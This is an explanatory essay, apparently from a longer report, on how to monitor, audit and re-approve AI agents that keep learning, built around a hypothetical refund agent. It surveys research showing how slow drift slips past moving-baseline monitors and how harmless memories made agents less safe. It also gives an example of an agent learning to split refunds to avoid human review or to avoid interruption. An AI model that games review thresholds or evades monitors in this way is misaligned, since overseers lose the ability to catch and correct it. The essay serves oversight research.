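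Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that shows an automatic reviewer the effects of a command. It runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, lists the changes and attempted network connections, and discards everything if the reviewer refuses. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 harmless tasks with identical commands. With the list, the reviewer blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1% of the harmless ones. Without it, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous ones.

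The researchers didn't test people, who might benefit just as much or might ignore a longer request. For the refund agent, a fuller request could show the customer's previous refunds, whether the courier confirmed the loss, and which saved memory the agent relied on.

A convincing trial would use experts reviewing their own systems, with real consequences for the work. The shop could add fake, incorrect refunds to the 100 large ones that its staff review each day, and have the payment software block the fakes whatever the reviewer decides. It could randomly assign reviewers to see 20 or 100 requests a day, in short or full versions. An automatic reviewer should judge the same cases, and the shop should count the valid refunds that each reviewer refuses, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error.

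The share of wrong refunds has to be the same in every group, because people may pay more attention when mistakes are common. If two in every 100 requests are test cases, someone who reviews 100 requests a day would see 100 test cases in 50 days, enough to measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Someone who reviews 20 a day would need 250 days to see as many, so a trial of shorter queues needs many reviewers or several companies that pool their results.

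## Can a monitor tell useful learning from harmful drift?

People who review only some of an agent's actions need to know when to look. A metric-based trigger signals this by comparing the agent's present behaviour with a baseline. But useful learning and harmful drift both move the agent away from that baseline. Supporters of monitoring think a well-chosen measurement can separate the two. Sceptics expect a monitor either to interrupt every improvement or to miss gradual harm.

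The same process can produce both useful learning and harmful drift. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports tests of seven published memory systems for agents. As the agents kept updating their memories, every system fell below its best performance in at least one setting, with no attacker involved. In another test, four models that managed their own memories all did better at first than they had without a memory, then got worse, and one ended up below its starting point.

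### Five agents and fifty questions

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learn from one another. Each was a small language model with a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had right answers that never changed. The other ten were like questions about today's weather, and the right answer to each had a 4% chance of changing in every round. Each agent began with the answers to a different share of the questions and received updates only for its own share. To keep up with the other questions, it had to ask the other agents, five questions at a time.

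Some agents saved an answer only if they judged that they didn't already have one. Their accuracy on the ten changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. Agents that saved new answers and favoured recent ones did much better on those questions. Both kinds of agent got nearly all of the other 40 right.

The researchers then monitored a group that kept learning. They put the questions to every agent, measured how similar the answers were across agents and rounds, and reduced the result to one number per round, S. The monitor had no answer key, so S shows how much the group's answers have changed but not whether they are right. A control chart raised an alarm when S was more than k standard deviations from its past mean. The two baselines differ only in which earlier rounds, W, supply the mean and standard deviation for round t:

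$$\text{fixed: } W_t = \{1, \dots, T_0\} \qquad\qquad \text{moving: } W_t = \{t-w, \dots, t-1\}$$

The fixed baseline in the experiment came from rounds 100 to 300. As the agents learned the new answers, S drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. The moving baseline, which used the latest 200 rounds, followed the drift, and S stayed mostly within its limits.

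Next, the researchers made one agent harmful. From round 400, it sometimes gave the others a preset wrong response, which they could save and repeat. The chance of it giving that response rose to 75%, over 10 rounds in one run and over 800 in another. The moving baseline easily caught the quick change. In the slow case, the limits drifted along with S and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy declined and didn't recover.

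Helm and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each of three cases: no harmful agent, an agent that turned harmful over 100 rounds, and one that turned harmful over 800. To save money, they replaced the language model with simple rules that behaved much like it. The faster change caused a sharp rise in alarms whether k was 2, 3 or 5. The slower change caused fewer alarms at each value of k, and when k was 5 the results were almost the same as with no harmful agent.

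### Why slow changes escape

Suppose S jumps to a new level and stays there. A moving baseline of 200 rounds can reveal the jump only during the next 200 rounds. After that, the baseline contains only values from after the jump, so an alarm is no more likely than it was before the jump.

Helm and colleagues' main theorem extends this to gradual change. Any total shift below a certain ceiling can happen slowly enough to keep the chance of an alarm in any round arbitrarily close to the ordinary false-alarm rate, because each window contains only a small part of the shift. Switching to a cumulative sum doesn't solve the problem if its baseline also moves. A moving baseline therefore offers little protection against anyone who deliberately corrupts an agent slowly, or against equally slow harm that nobody intends.

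The proof assumes that a healthy system's scores are independent and always follow the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption does not hold in practice, or even in their own simulation. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow harmful change.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proves something close to this for any monitor that works from a single score. Suppose useful learning could raise or lower the share of refunds the shop's agent pays without a receipt by up to 0.5 percentage points a month, so the shop wants its monitor to ignore changes of that size. A harmful rise of 0.5 points a month then produces the same scores as permitted learning, and no analysis of those scores can separate the two. Even a harmful rise of one point a month can escape detection if useful learning lowers the share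 by half a point a month at the same time. This remains true however large the total change becomes.

The proof assumes that harm and learning affect the same score in the same way, so it would not apply to a monitor using a measurement on which they differ. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, the answers to 40 questions never changed, so the useful learning would probably not have affected a fixed baseline built only on those questions. But an organisation seldom knows beforehand which of its right answers will stay the same.

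### An error rate that rises by 0.1 points a month

Suppose the refund agent's new memories slowly make it worse, raising its error rate from the approved 1% to 1.1% in the first month, 1.2% in the second, and so on. Staff audit 6,000 refunds in a 30-day month. At the approved rate they would expect 60 errors, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so a fixed baseline with k at 3 raises an alarm at 84 errors.

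A moving baseline might compare each month's count with the previous month's. Both counts vary by chance, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11. The alarm goes off only if the count rises by at least 34, but the expected rise is always six.

| Month | Error rate | Wrong refunds expected in the audits | Chance of an alarm by then, fixed baseline | Chance of an alarm by then, moving baseline |
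|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 66 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 72 | 11% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 78 | 34% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 84 | 68% | 3% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 96 | 99% | 4% |
| 12 | 2.2% | 132 | Almost certain | 6% |

With the fixed baseline, the alarm sounds after about four months on average. By the end of the fourth month, the shop has paid about 600 extra wrong refunds, worth $30,000. With the moving baseline, the shop would probably get no alarm all year and would lose about $234,000.

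With a longer window, such as a moving baseline averaged over the previous twelve months, this rise would set off the alarm after four or five months. But a long window also keeps old behaviour in the baseline, so a harmless change can cause alarms for most of a year. Some harmful changes will also be too slow to set off the alarm, whatever the window's length.

Monitors in commercial use often have short windows. *MOSS* (2026) describes one for search and recommendation systems that compares the average over the last 7 days with the average over the last 30 to catch slow decline. For the refund agent, the two averages would differ by only 0.04 percentage points, or about half a wrong refund in 1,400 weekly audits.

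Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) go further in *The Window Dilemma*, arguing that the choice of window partly determines whether a detector finds a change at all. People can seldom check afterwards whether a real change took place. On 11 data streams, ordinary models often predicted better than models that reset themselves when a detector reported drift. These findings are a reason to retest the refund agent every week even if no alarm has gone off.

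The fixed baseline worked well in the refund example because it tracked errors, but it works badly for tracking behaviour. Suppose the agent learns to confirm lost parcels with the courier, so it correctly pays more claims without a receipt, and their share of refunds rises from 2% to 6%. If the baseline is fixed at January's level, the higher share sets off an alarm every month, and staff will soon ignore it. With a one-month moving baseline, the alarm goes off when the practice changes, the manager checks it, and the alarms stop.

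In one simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), an agent's use of low-risk tools fell from 72% of its actions to 26%. Each action was permitted, so a check on single actions found no violations, but a comparison with a fixed baseline, the agent's behaviour at approval, showed the change. The comparison would have shown just as large a change if the agent had found a better way to work.

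### Outcomes against a fixed standard

The shop could therefore use both baselines, comparing outcomes with a fixed standard and behaviour with the recent past. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test for the first part. It ignores any change that doesn't make results worse, and raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

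U₀ is a cautiously high estimate of the error rate at approval, L is a cautiously low estimate of the average error rate since then, and ε is the increase the owner will tolerate. Like the sequential tests for staged rollouts, this test limits false alarms no matter how often staff check.

The average since approval reacts slowly, because months of good results offset later bad ones. In the example above, the refund agent's average error rate takes nine months to reach 1.5%, and by then the current rate is 1.9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the remedy of starting a new test at every point in time and responding to the first one that raises an alarm.

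The test needs known right answers, and an automatic reviewer can help when these are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge many cases and a small set of true answers to correct the model's bias. Suppose an automatic reviewer judges 3% of the month's unaudited refunds to be wrong. It also judges 3% of the audited refunds to be wrong, but staff find that only 1.2% are. The reviewer overstates errors by 1.8 points, so the corrected estimate for the unaudited refunds is 1.2%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the reviewer is poor, but a poor reviewer adds little precision.

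This approach avoids the trade-off if outcome data is prompt and reliable. The shop has to tolerate changes in how its agent works, but it need not tolerate a steady rise in wrong refunds. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, someone with the answer key could have noticed the lasting fall in accuracy that the moving baseline missed. Their conjecture is therefore persuasive for monitors that track only behaviour, but much less so for those that also have good outcome data.

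A fixed standard doesn't show why results got worse. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) proposes running a non-learning copy of the agent on the same stream of tasks. The shop could freeze a copy of January's agent and let it propose decisions on current claims without paying any of them. As in a canary test, both versions would face the same conditions, so harder claims would affect both. If the learning agent's error rate is 3% and the copy's is 2.5%, the new memories are probably adding half a percentage point to the error rate.

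The reference version may need to change, for instance when the agent has improved and the shop wants to keep the gain. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends replacing it only after a separate test of the new version against the old one. Somebody must also decide to make the replacement. Small losses can still add up, but barring testing errors, they can't exceed the total the owner has allowed.

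### When outcomes come late or can't be judged

Some outcomes arrive too late for a monitor to use. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) covers a model used in mental health, where the true outcome may take months or years to emerge. In the simulation, the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Monitors that tracked the inputs gave no reliable warning. When outcomes were available immediately, a monitor that tracked them raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but with realistic delays it raised none before the simulation ended.

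*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a way for software to estimate errors before the correct answers arrive. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods rely on assumptions about the model that are difficult to check. Tests in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed that they also miss changes in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same.

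Other outcomes are hard to judge. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. In one group, an AI agent handled some routine chats while the workers supervised it. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, and the company counted repeat contacts about the same problem over seven days.

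The two measures also gave conflicting results. Customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that the agent could handle, but were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. A trigger based on ratings might have stopped the agent, while one based on repeat contacts would have let it continue. Statistical methods can't determine which measure should count, so the agent's owner has to decide in advance.

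### When should a person step in?

Some monitors ignore outcomes and try to detect when an agent gets into trouble. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, published in June 2026, tested this approach on records of a coding agent's work. The monitor kept a running score, from 0 to 1, of the "frustration" a human developer would feel after the same setbacks, along with two similar scores. It called for an intervention whenever any score exceeded its threshold.

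These triggers fired on 39% to 83% of the actions in five records of 28 to 59 actions each. Frustration passed its threshold of 0.7 between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed above it, so the alarm remained on until the end.

The paper first attributed the monitor's firing rates to the agents, which seemed to build up frustration faster than it faded. A later version corrects this. The software had recorded no time passing between actions, so the frustration score could never fade, and it had no rule that could lower the score when an agent recovered. The firing rates are still correct, but they result from these faults in the monitor and are not evidence about the agents.

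A follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), let the score fade as intended and varied the time between actions in 20 records. When the gap was one second or less, the alarm was on almost constantly after it first fired, but it hardly ever fired when the gap was a minute or more. A shop would have the same problem with a complaint score that halves every week. Even if the agent's error rate never changed, a busy December could keep the alarm on and a quiet February could keep it off. A cumulative sum that counts cases instead of days avoids this.

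Modgil also tested a trigger that fires only when the score rises past 0.7 and can't fire again until the score has fallen below 0.5. It fired at most three times in any record, which ended the constant alarms, but the remaining alarms still didn't match the moments people had chosen.

Those choices are a weak standard, because the three annotators barely agreed. They all marked the same record of 56 actions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of them, but they never all flagged the same action. Their agreement on where to step in was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions. Because the annotators marked only one record, the study can't show how much people disagree in general.

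People agree more when the question is narrower. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer science students whether an agent should go ahead with the proposed action in each of 156 short scenarios. Their agreement was 0.54 on a similar scale. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared one annotator with a rule-based program on whether to intervene in 60 runs. Their agreement was 0.79, rising to 0.90 after the annotator's typing mistakes were corrected. These studies used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a trigger should rest on a question such as "Was this refund correct under the policy?" instead of "Is the agent in trouble?" The shop could check its own standard by having two auditors judge the same 200 refunds.

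Some of the disagreement may reflect habit. In 400 records of people using web agents, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) identifies four styles of supervision, ranging from leaving the agent alone to taking over completely. Models trained on these styles predicted interventions much better than models without that training.

Timing may still matter despite the disagreement. In the Alibaba trial, workers kept up the quality of service when the software alerted them to a problem that the agent couldn't solve. They did less well and put in less effort when it alerted them because the customer was already upset. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in early. But the trial didn't randomly assign chats to early or late intervention, so the late ones may have been harder.

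### What would settle the question

Researchers don't know how often learning agents get worse without an attacker. Chen and colleagues point out that experiments with attacks, or with lessons that transfer badly, don't measure this, and they call for separate tests of ordinary learning.

A good test would follow many agents doing real work for a year, each with a frozen copy that proposes decisions on the same cases. Auditors would judge both sets of decisions without knowing which agent made them or whether an alarm had gone off. Researchers could then run fixed and moving baselines on the same records and count how many alarms came before a decline, how many came before an improvement, and how long each took.

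No single company could run this test, because its agent has only one history. If a tenth of agents got worse, a test of 100 agents would include ten that did. A monitor that caught seven of those ten could have a true detection rate between 35% and 93%. With 1,000 agents, if the monitor caught 70 of the 100 that got worse, the range would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

A monitor could call someone in before the outcomes were known if changes in behaviour came mostly before declines. If they came before improvements just as often, owners would have to wait for audited outcomes.

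## Does an approval still hold after the agent has learned?

Until audited outcomes arrive, a shop relies on its earlier approval, which was based on tests of a version of the agent that has since changed. Staged rollouts and one-time approvals both depend on a good record predicting good behaviour later. People who would lock an agent at approval think a good record can't predict this for anything that learns, while supporters of change plans think it can as long as the learning stays within tested limits.

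### Harmless lessons that made agents less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, published in April 2026. They gave agents a memory of past work without changing the underlying models' weights. The memories came only from harmless tasks, 812 on websites such as shops and forums and 269 in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, with and without the memories, and measured how often they behaved unsafely.

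| Model | Browser requests, before → after | Web tool tasks, before → after | Household tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
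| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the individual rises could be chance, such as Claude carrying out 23 of the 100 browser requests instead of 17. A rise in every comparison is much harder to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share models and memories.

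In a second set of runs, the agents kept adding to their memories as they worked, and the researchers tested them every 10 or 20 steps. The unsafe share rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. One agent continued for more than 800 steps, and its unsafe share rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

Longer instructions can also make a model behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o acted unsafely on 37% of the browser requests with no memories, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories. The memories recorded how to get things done but seldom when to stop. Agents became even less safe when they retrieved more memories at once.

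Some of the rise came from greater competence rather than lost caution. Three annotators looked at cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In up to 39% of these cases, depending on the model and test, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that the agent could finish a task it had previously failed. An approval that counted those earlier failures as safe behaviour is out of date, even if the agent has not become less cautious.

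When GPT-4o's memory included refusals of harmful tasks, most of the rise disappeared, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. For example, a refund agent that remembers rejecting many fraudulent claims might start turning away honest customers.

These models are well behind today's best, and the harmful tasks were deliberate tests, so the figures don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary work. They do show a gap in the shop's weekly test on 4,000 old claims. Suppose 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, so the test contains 20. If the share of fraudulent claims the agent paid rose from 17% to 23%, the test would find about one more error, which nobody would notice. A separate set of 1,000 fraudulent claims would show about 60 more errors, five times the ordinary variation. A test for a learning agent needs plenty of cases that the agent should refuse, even if they are rare in its daily work.

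### Two tests that agreed 56% of the time

A change plan depends on the test that each update must pass. *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, published in September 2026, measured how well such a test predicts later performance. Its agents traded in a simulated market and could revise their written instructions after each of five practice rounds. At each revision, an agent proposed several candidate versions, and a first test guided the choice among them. The researchers then tested every candidate on market episodes that had not been used to make the choice.

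The two tests agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss on a yes-or-no verdict. Adding safeguards that required an improvement and limited losses on earlier cases left agreement at 55.8%. The safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but largely by accepting far fewer updates of any kind, and missed improvements rose from none to 16.5%.

The 56% figure comes from one updating method in one artificial market. The shop's test may predict better because it is much larger, at 4,000 claims, and because refund claims probably vary less than markets do. The shop can measure the agreement for its own test by comparing each week's result with the following week's audits.

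An average gain can also hide a loss that matters to an individual agent's owner. If nine agents each gain two points and a tenth loses eight, the average still rises by one point. One method in the study, SkillOpt, beat a non-learning agent by 0.76 points on new tasks similar to those it had practised. In separate runs, agents learned one skill and then practised unrelated ones. The original skill declined in 20.8% of SkillOpt's runs, slightly less often than for the non-learning agent, whose scores varied only by chance. But SkillOpt's worst tenth of runs lost 12.7 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the non-learning agent.

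The order of the practice rounds mattered too. Given the same five rounds in three different orders, SkillOpt finished 5.6 points ahead of the non-learning agent in one order and 3.9 points behind in another. Another method, SkillBoost, did badly in the first of those two orders and well in the second. Three orders are too few to measure the effect precisely. Still, if the shop opened a second branch with a copy of its refund agent, the two copies would see different claims in a different order, and after a month one copy's record would be poor evidence of how the other would perform.

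### What a clean day proves

A test measures the agent as it is when tested. To apply the result to a later version, the owner needs some reason to think the two versions cause harm at similar rates.

Suppose the refund agent starts using its new memories every morning. On Monday it pays 2,000 refunds and misdirects none. By the rule of three, Monday's version misdirects at most 3 in 2,000 payments, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The shop's standard is 0.01%, so Monday's refunds are too few to show that this version meets it. By Tuesday morning, the agent is no longer the version the shop measured.

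Fifteen clean days would give 30,000 claims, enough to meet the standard if the agent never changed. With a new version each day, let p₁ to p₁₅ be the daily rates of misdirected payments. The chance of a clean record is then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{15}(1-p_i)^{2000} \approx e^{-2000\,(p_1+\dots+p_{15})}$$

This is at least 5% only if the fifteen rates add up to 0.15% or less, so their average is at most 0.01%. The record therefore shows that the past fifteen days met the standard on average, but it doesn't limit the rate on day sixteen without a further assumption.

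The shop could assume that each day's update is like a random draw from the same pool. Employers make a similar assumption when they don't retest clerks every morning, but they have watched many clerks learn. Even if the assumption holds for the agent, the shop then has to count days instead of claims. Suppose a bad update always misdirects enough payments to be noticed within a day. Fifteen clean days are still compatible with a bad update on 18% of days, because a clean run that long would then have about a 5% chance of occurring (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a bad update on more than 1% of days by the same standard takes about 300 clean days.

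The other assumption is that a day's learning can raise the rate by at most some small amount δ. Evidence then carries over but loses value with age. After k clean days, tomorrow's rate is at most

$$\frac{0.0015}{k} + \frac{\delta\,(k+1)}{2}$$

As clean days accumulate, the first term shrinks, but the second grows because the older days come from versions of the agent further from tomorrow's. If δ is 0.001 percentage points, or 1 payment in 100,000, the limits are as follows.

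| Clean days counted | From the clean record | Allowance for learning | Limit on tomorrow's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150% | 0.001% | 0.151% |
| 5 | 0.030% | 0.003% | 0.033% |
| 17 | 0.009% | 0.009% | 0.018% |
| 60 | 0.003% | 0.031% | 0.033% |

The shop can get no lower than 0.018%, using the latest 17 days. To reach 0.01%, it would need to know that a day's learning adds less than about 1 misdirected payment in 300,000.

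That would be hard to defend for an agent's judgement. If 1% of customers' messages contain a stranger's account number, one saved note to use whatever account number appears in a message could make the agent misdirect 20 payments the next day. That is 1,000 times the change assumed in the table.

The assumption is reasonable when the harm depends on a part of the system that learning can't change. If the payment software runs a fixed check on receiving accounts, the rate of misdirected payments hardly depends on the agent's memory. Thirty thousand clean payments are then good evidence about tomorrow's payments, as long as nobody has changed the check. They don't give the shop the same assurance about how the agent will treat customers without receipts, because that depends on the notes the agent saves.

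### An approved update that harms another system

An approval can also lapse when the agent has learned nothing. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from four vendors, each assessed separately. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications after surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff when their vital signs worsen. To avoid needless alarms, C requires larger changes before it alerts staff about patients whom A has rated as low risk.

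A's vendor then retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. The vendor had described this update in an approved change plan, and it makes A more accurate for elderly people. But A's "low-risk" rating now covers a different group of patients from the one C's vendor used to set C's alarm limits. If some patients move from high risk to low, C will wait longer before it calls anyone to their beds. C may therefore get worse even though nobody has changed it. A fourth system uses C's output to help decide who can go home.

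Each vendor can show that it followed the rules. CERRE points out that the combined risk may have changed even if no single system has undergone a substantial modification, and that the law doesn't make clear who must respond. Someone first has to notice that A's update affects C. The hospital is best placed to notice because it connected the systems. Before accepting the update, it could run A and C together on old patient records and count how many deteriorating patients C would now flag late.

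The refund agent depends on other systems in the same way. Suppose the courier starts marking parcels left with a neighbour as "delivered". The agent would refuse valid claims from customers who never got their parcels. The daily audit would miss these errors, since staff sample only the refunds the agent paid. The shop should list the outside data its approval relies on, ask each supplier for notice of changes, and audit some refusals as well.

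### When stopping the agent teaches it something

Human interventions are part of an agent's experience, so a trigger can change the behaviour it was meant to control. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting one inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and brings it in. The average reward for going outside drops to about 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

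Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, while Sarsa uses the action the agent took, including one a person forced on it.

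Suppose a refund agent learns by Sarsa or Q-learning. It gets a reward of 1 for settling a $600 complaint with one large refund and 0.8 for splitting the refund to avoid review. Reviewers intervene in half of the large refunds and pass them to a clerk, which gives the agent a reward of 0. If we ignore discounting, an agent using Sarsa estimates the value of proposing a large refund at 0.5, so it learns to split refunds. An agent using Q-learning estimates it at 1, so it keeps submitting large refunds for review.

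Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again, and that a simple modification gives Sarsa the same property. The proof requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, an agent that never stops trying every action, and interruptions that leave some room for exploration. A language-model agent that writes notes on its past cases meets few of these conditions. Its notes include any interruptions, so it probably behaves more like unmodified Sarsa.

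The proof also assumes that the reward is already correct, so an interruption carries no information about the task. That holds when the cause is rain or a reviewer's illness, but not when a reviewer refuses a refund because the customer wasn't entitled to it, since the shop wants the agent to learn from that refusal. Deleting every interrupted case wouldn't help, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it can introduce a bias of its own. The agent's memory would contain only large refunds that reviewers had approved, and the agent might conclude that large refunds are always right. The shop could instead save the reviewer's reason, such as "no proof of purchase", and leave out how long the claim waited.

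*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment that deliberately used interventions to teach an agent. A person watched for four and a half hours as the agent learned to play Atari games, and blocked any move that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked move. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking.

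In Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were easy to recognise, none occurred. In Road Runner, where they were more varied, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001 but never reached zero, because the agent found situations that the blocking program misjudged. Saunders and colleagues explain that the program had learned from the agent's early behaviour, which changed as the agent improved. They suggest bringing the person back at intervals to provide new examples. An automatic reviewer could also go out of date after it is approved, just like the agent it checks.

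In a 2017 experiment with Atari agents, researchers removed the block on catastrophic actions after the phase of human oversight but kept a large penalty for catastrophes. The agent never stopped causing them. In Pong, it gradually forgot how bad they were and had to cause more to learn it again. The same could happen in a staged rollout, where a company may remove an approval gate because an agent has behaved well behind it. Today's agents are very different, so the result doesn't show that they will forget in this way, but it is a reason to test for it.

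Later work on robots trains on interventions more freely. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward, so the robot learns to avoid situations that make people step in. This works well if people step in only when something is wrong, but if they also step in when they're merely nervous, the robot learns to avoid whatever makes them nervous. In the *UniIntervene++* system, a second agent decides when to intervene and learns alongside the first, with human takeover as a backstop. Approval of such a system has to cover two changing agents.

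### Re-testing by date, by change or by kind of change

If an approval applies only to the version tested, the owner must decide when to test again. For example, the refund agent might save 50 memories a day, and each test might use 4,000 old claims.

| When the shop re-tests | Work involved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 4,000 test claims for 14,000 live ones | If new memories take effect at once, a bad one can work for up to a week |
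| After every change | 200,000 test claims a day for 2,000 live ones | Misses changes outside the agent |
| After certain kinds of change | Depends on the list | Misses harmful changes that the list treats as minor |

Testing after every change would take 100 times as much computing as the agent's real work, and would soon favour memories that happened to suit the 4,000 test claims. Testing a week's memories together, before the agent may use any of them, avoids most of that computing, but useful memories also have to wait until Monday. If a batch of 350 fails and one memory caused the failure, the shop can find it in about nine more tests by testing half the batch, then half of the half that fails, and so on.

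Sorting changes by kind, as effect ceilings already require, works well for rare, recognisable changes such as a new model or tool. It works badly for memories, because harmful and harmless notes look similar, and it doesn't catch a courier changing the meaning of "delivered" without notice. Only a test scheduled by date and using recent claims will catch that. The shop audits about 6,000 refunds a month, so it can easily replace 1,000 of its old test claims each month with newly audited ones.

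Recent claims also matter because old tests can block the changes an agent most needs. In one run reported in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the rules of the market had just changed. One candidate set of instructions gained 12.1 points on the new task and lost 2.9 on the earlier ones, while another lost 8.9 on the new task and gained 5.3 on the earlier ones. The safeguards rejected both, and the agent kept its old behaviour. If the agent had taken the candidate with the best average, it would have chosen the second, which suited the old market rules.

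When an agent fails a test, the owner has to repair it, and Chen and colleagues point out that repair is harder to prove than failure. One bad refund is enough to show that a note is harmful, but deleting the note doesn't show that the agent is safe again, because the agent may already have built a routine from it or copied it into another memory. The shop should therefore restore the whole memory to its state before the note was added, and re-test the agent once it has started learning again.

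The most practical approval for the refund agent might cover only the memory frozen on Friday, one model version and the courier's current data format, and expire after seven days. Software can run the test and renew the approval, so the finance director wouldn't have to sign every week. If the agent failed the test, the approval expired or anything it covered changed, the agent's refunds would wait for a person until the agent passed again.

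### Measuring how long an approval lasts

Nobody has measured how quickly an approval loses its value in ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues' longest run lasted just over 800 steps, less than half a day's work for the refund agent. The agents in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* had five chances to update. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning.

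Companies could collect the missing evidence by keeping a copy of every version. If 100 refund agents updated their memories weekly for a year, researchers would have 5,200 versions to test. They should test each version on the original approval test, a set of new claims and a set of claims it ought to refuse. At 6,000 claims per version, that comes to about 30 million test claims, compared with 73 million live ones, so the cost would be large but not prohibitive. The researchers would also need to log which memories, tools and outside data changed each week.

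The pattern of failures would matter as much as the number. If results worsened slowly and at a similar pace in most agents, an owner could use the curve to set an expiry date for the approval and test on schedule. If most agents stayed sound for months and a few failed after a single update, scheduled tests would catch those failures too late, and owners would have to test each batch before use. If the failures mostly followed new models, new tools or changes in outside data, owners could leave ordinary memories to the weekly test and have people review only those other changes.
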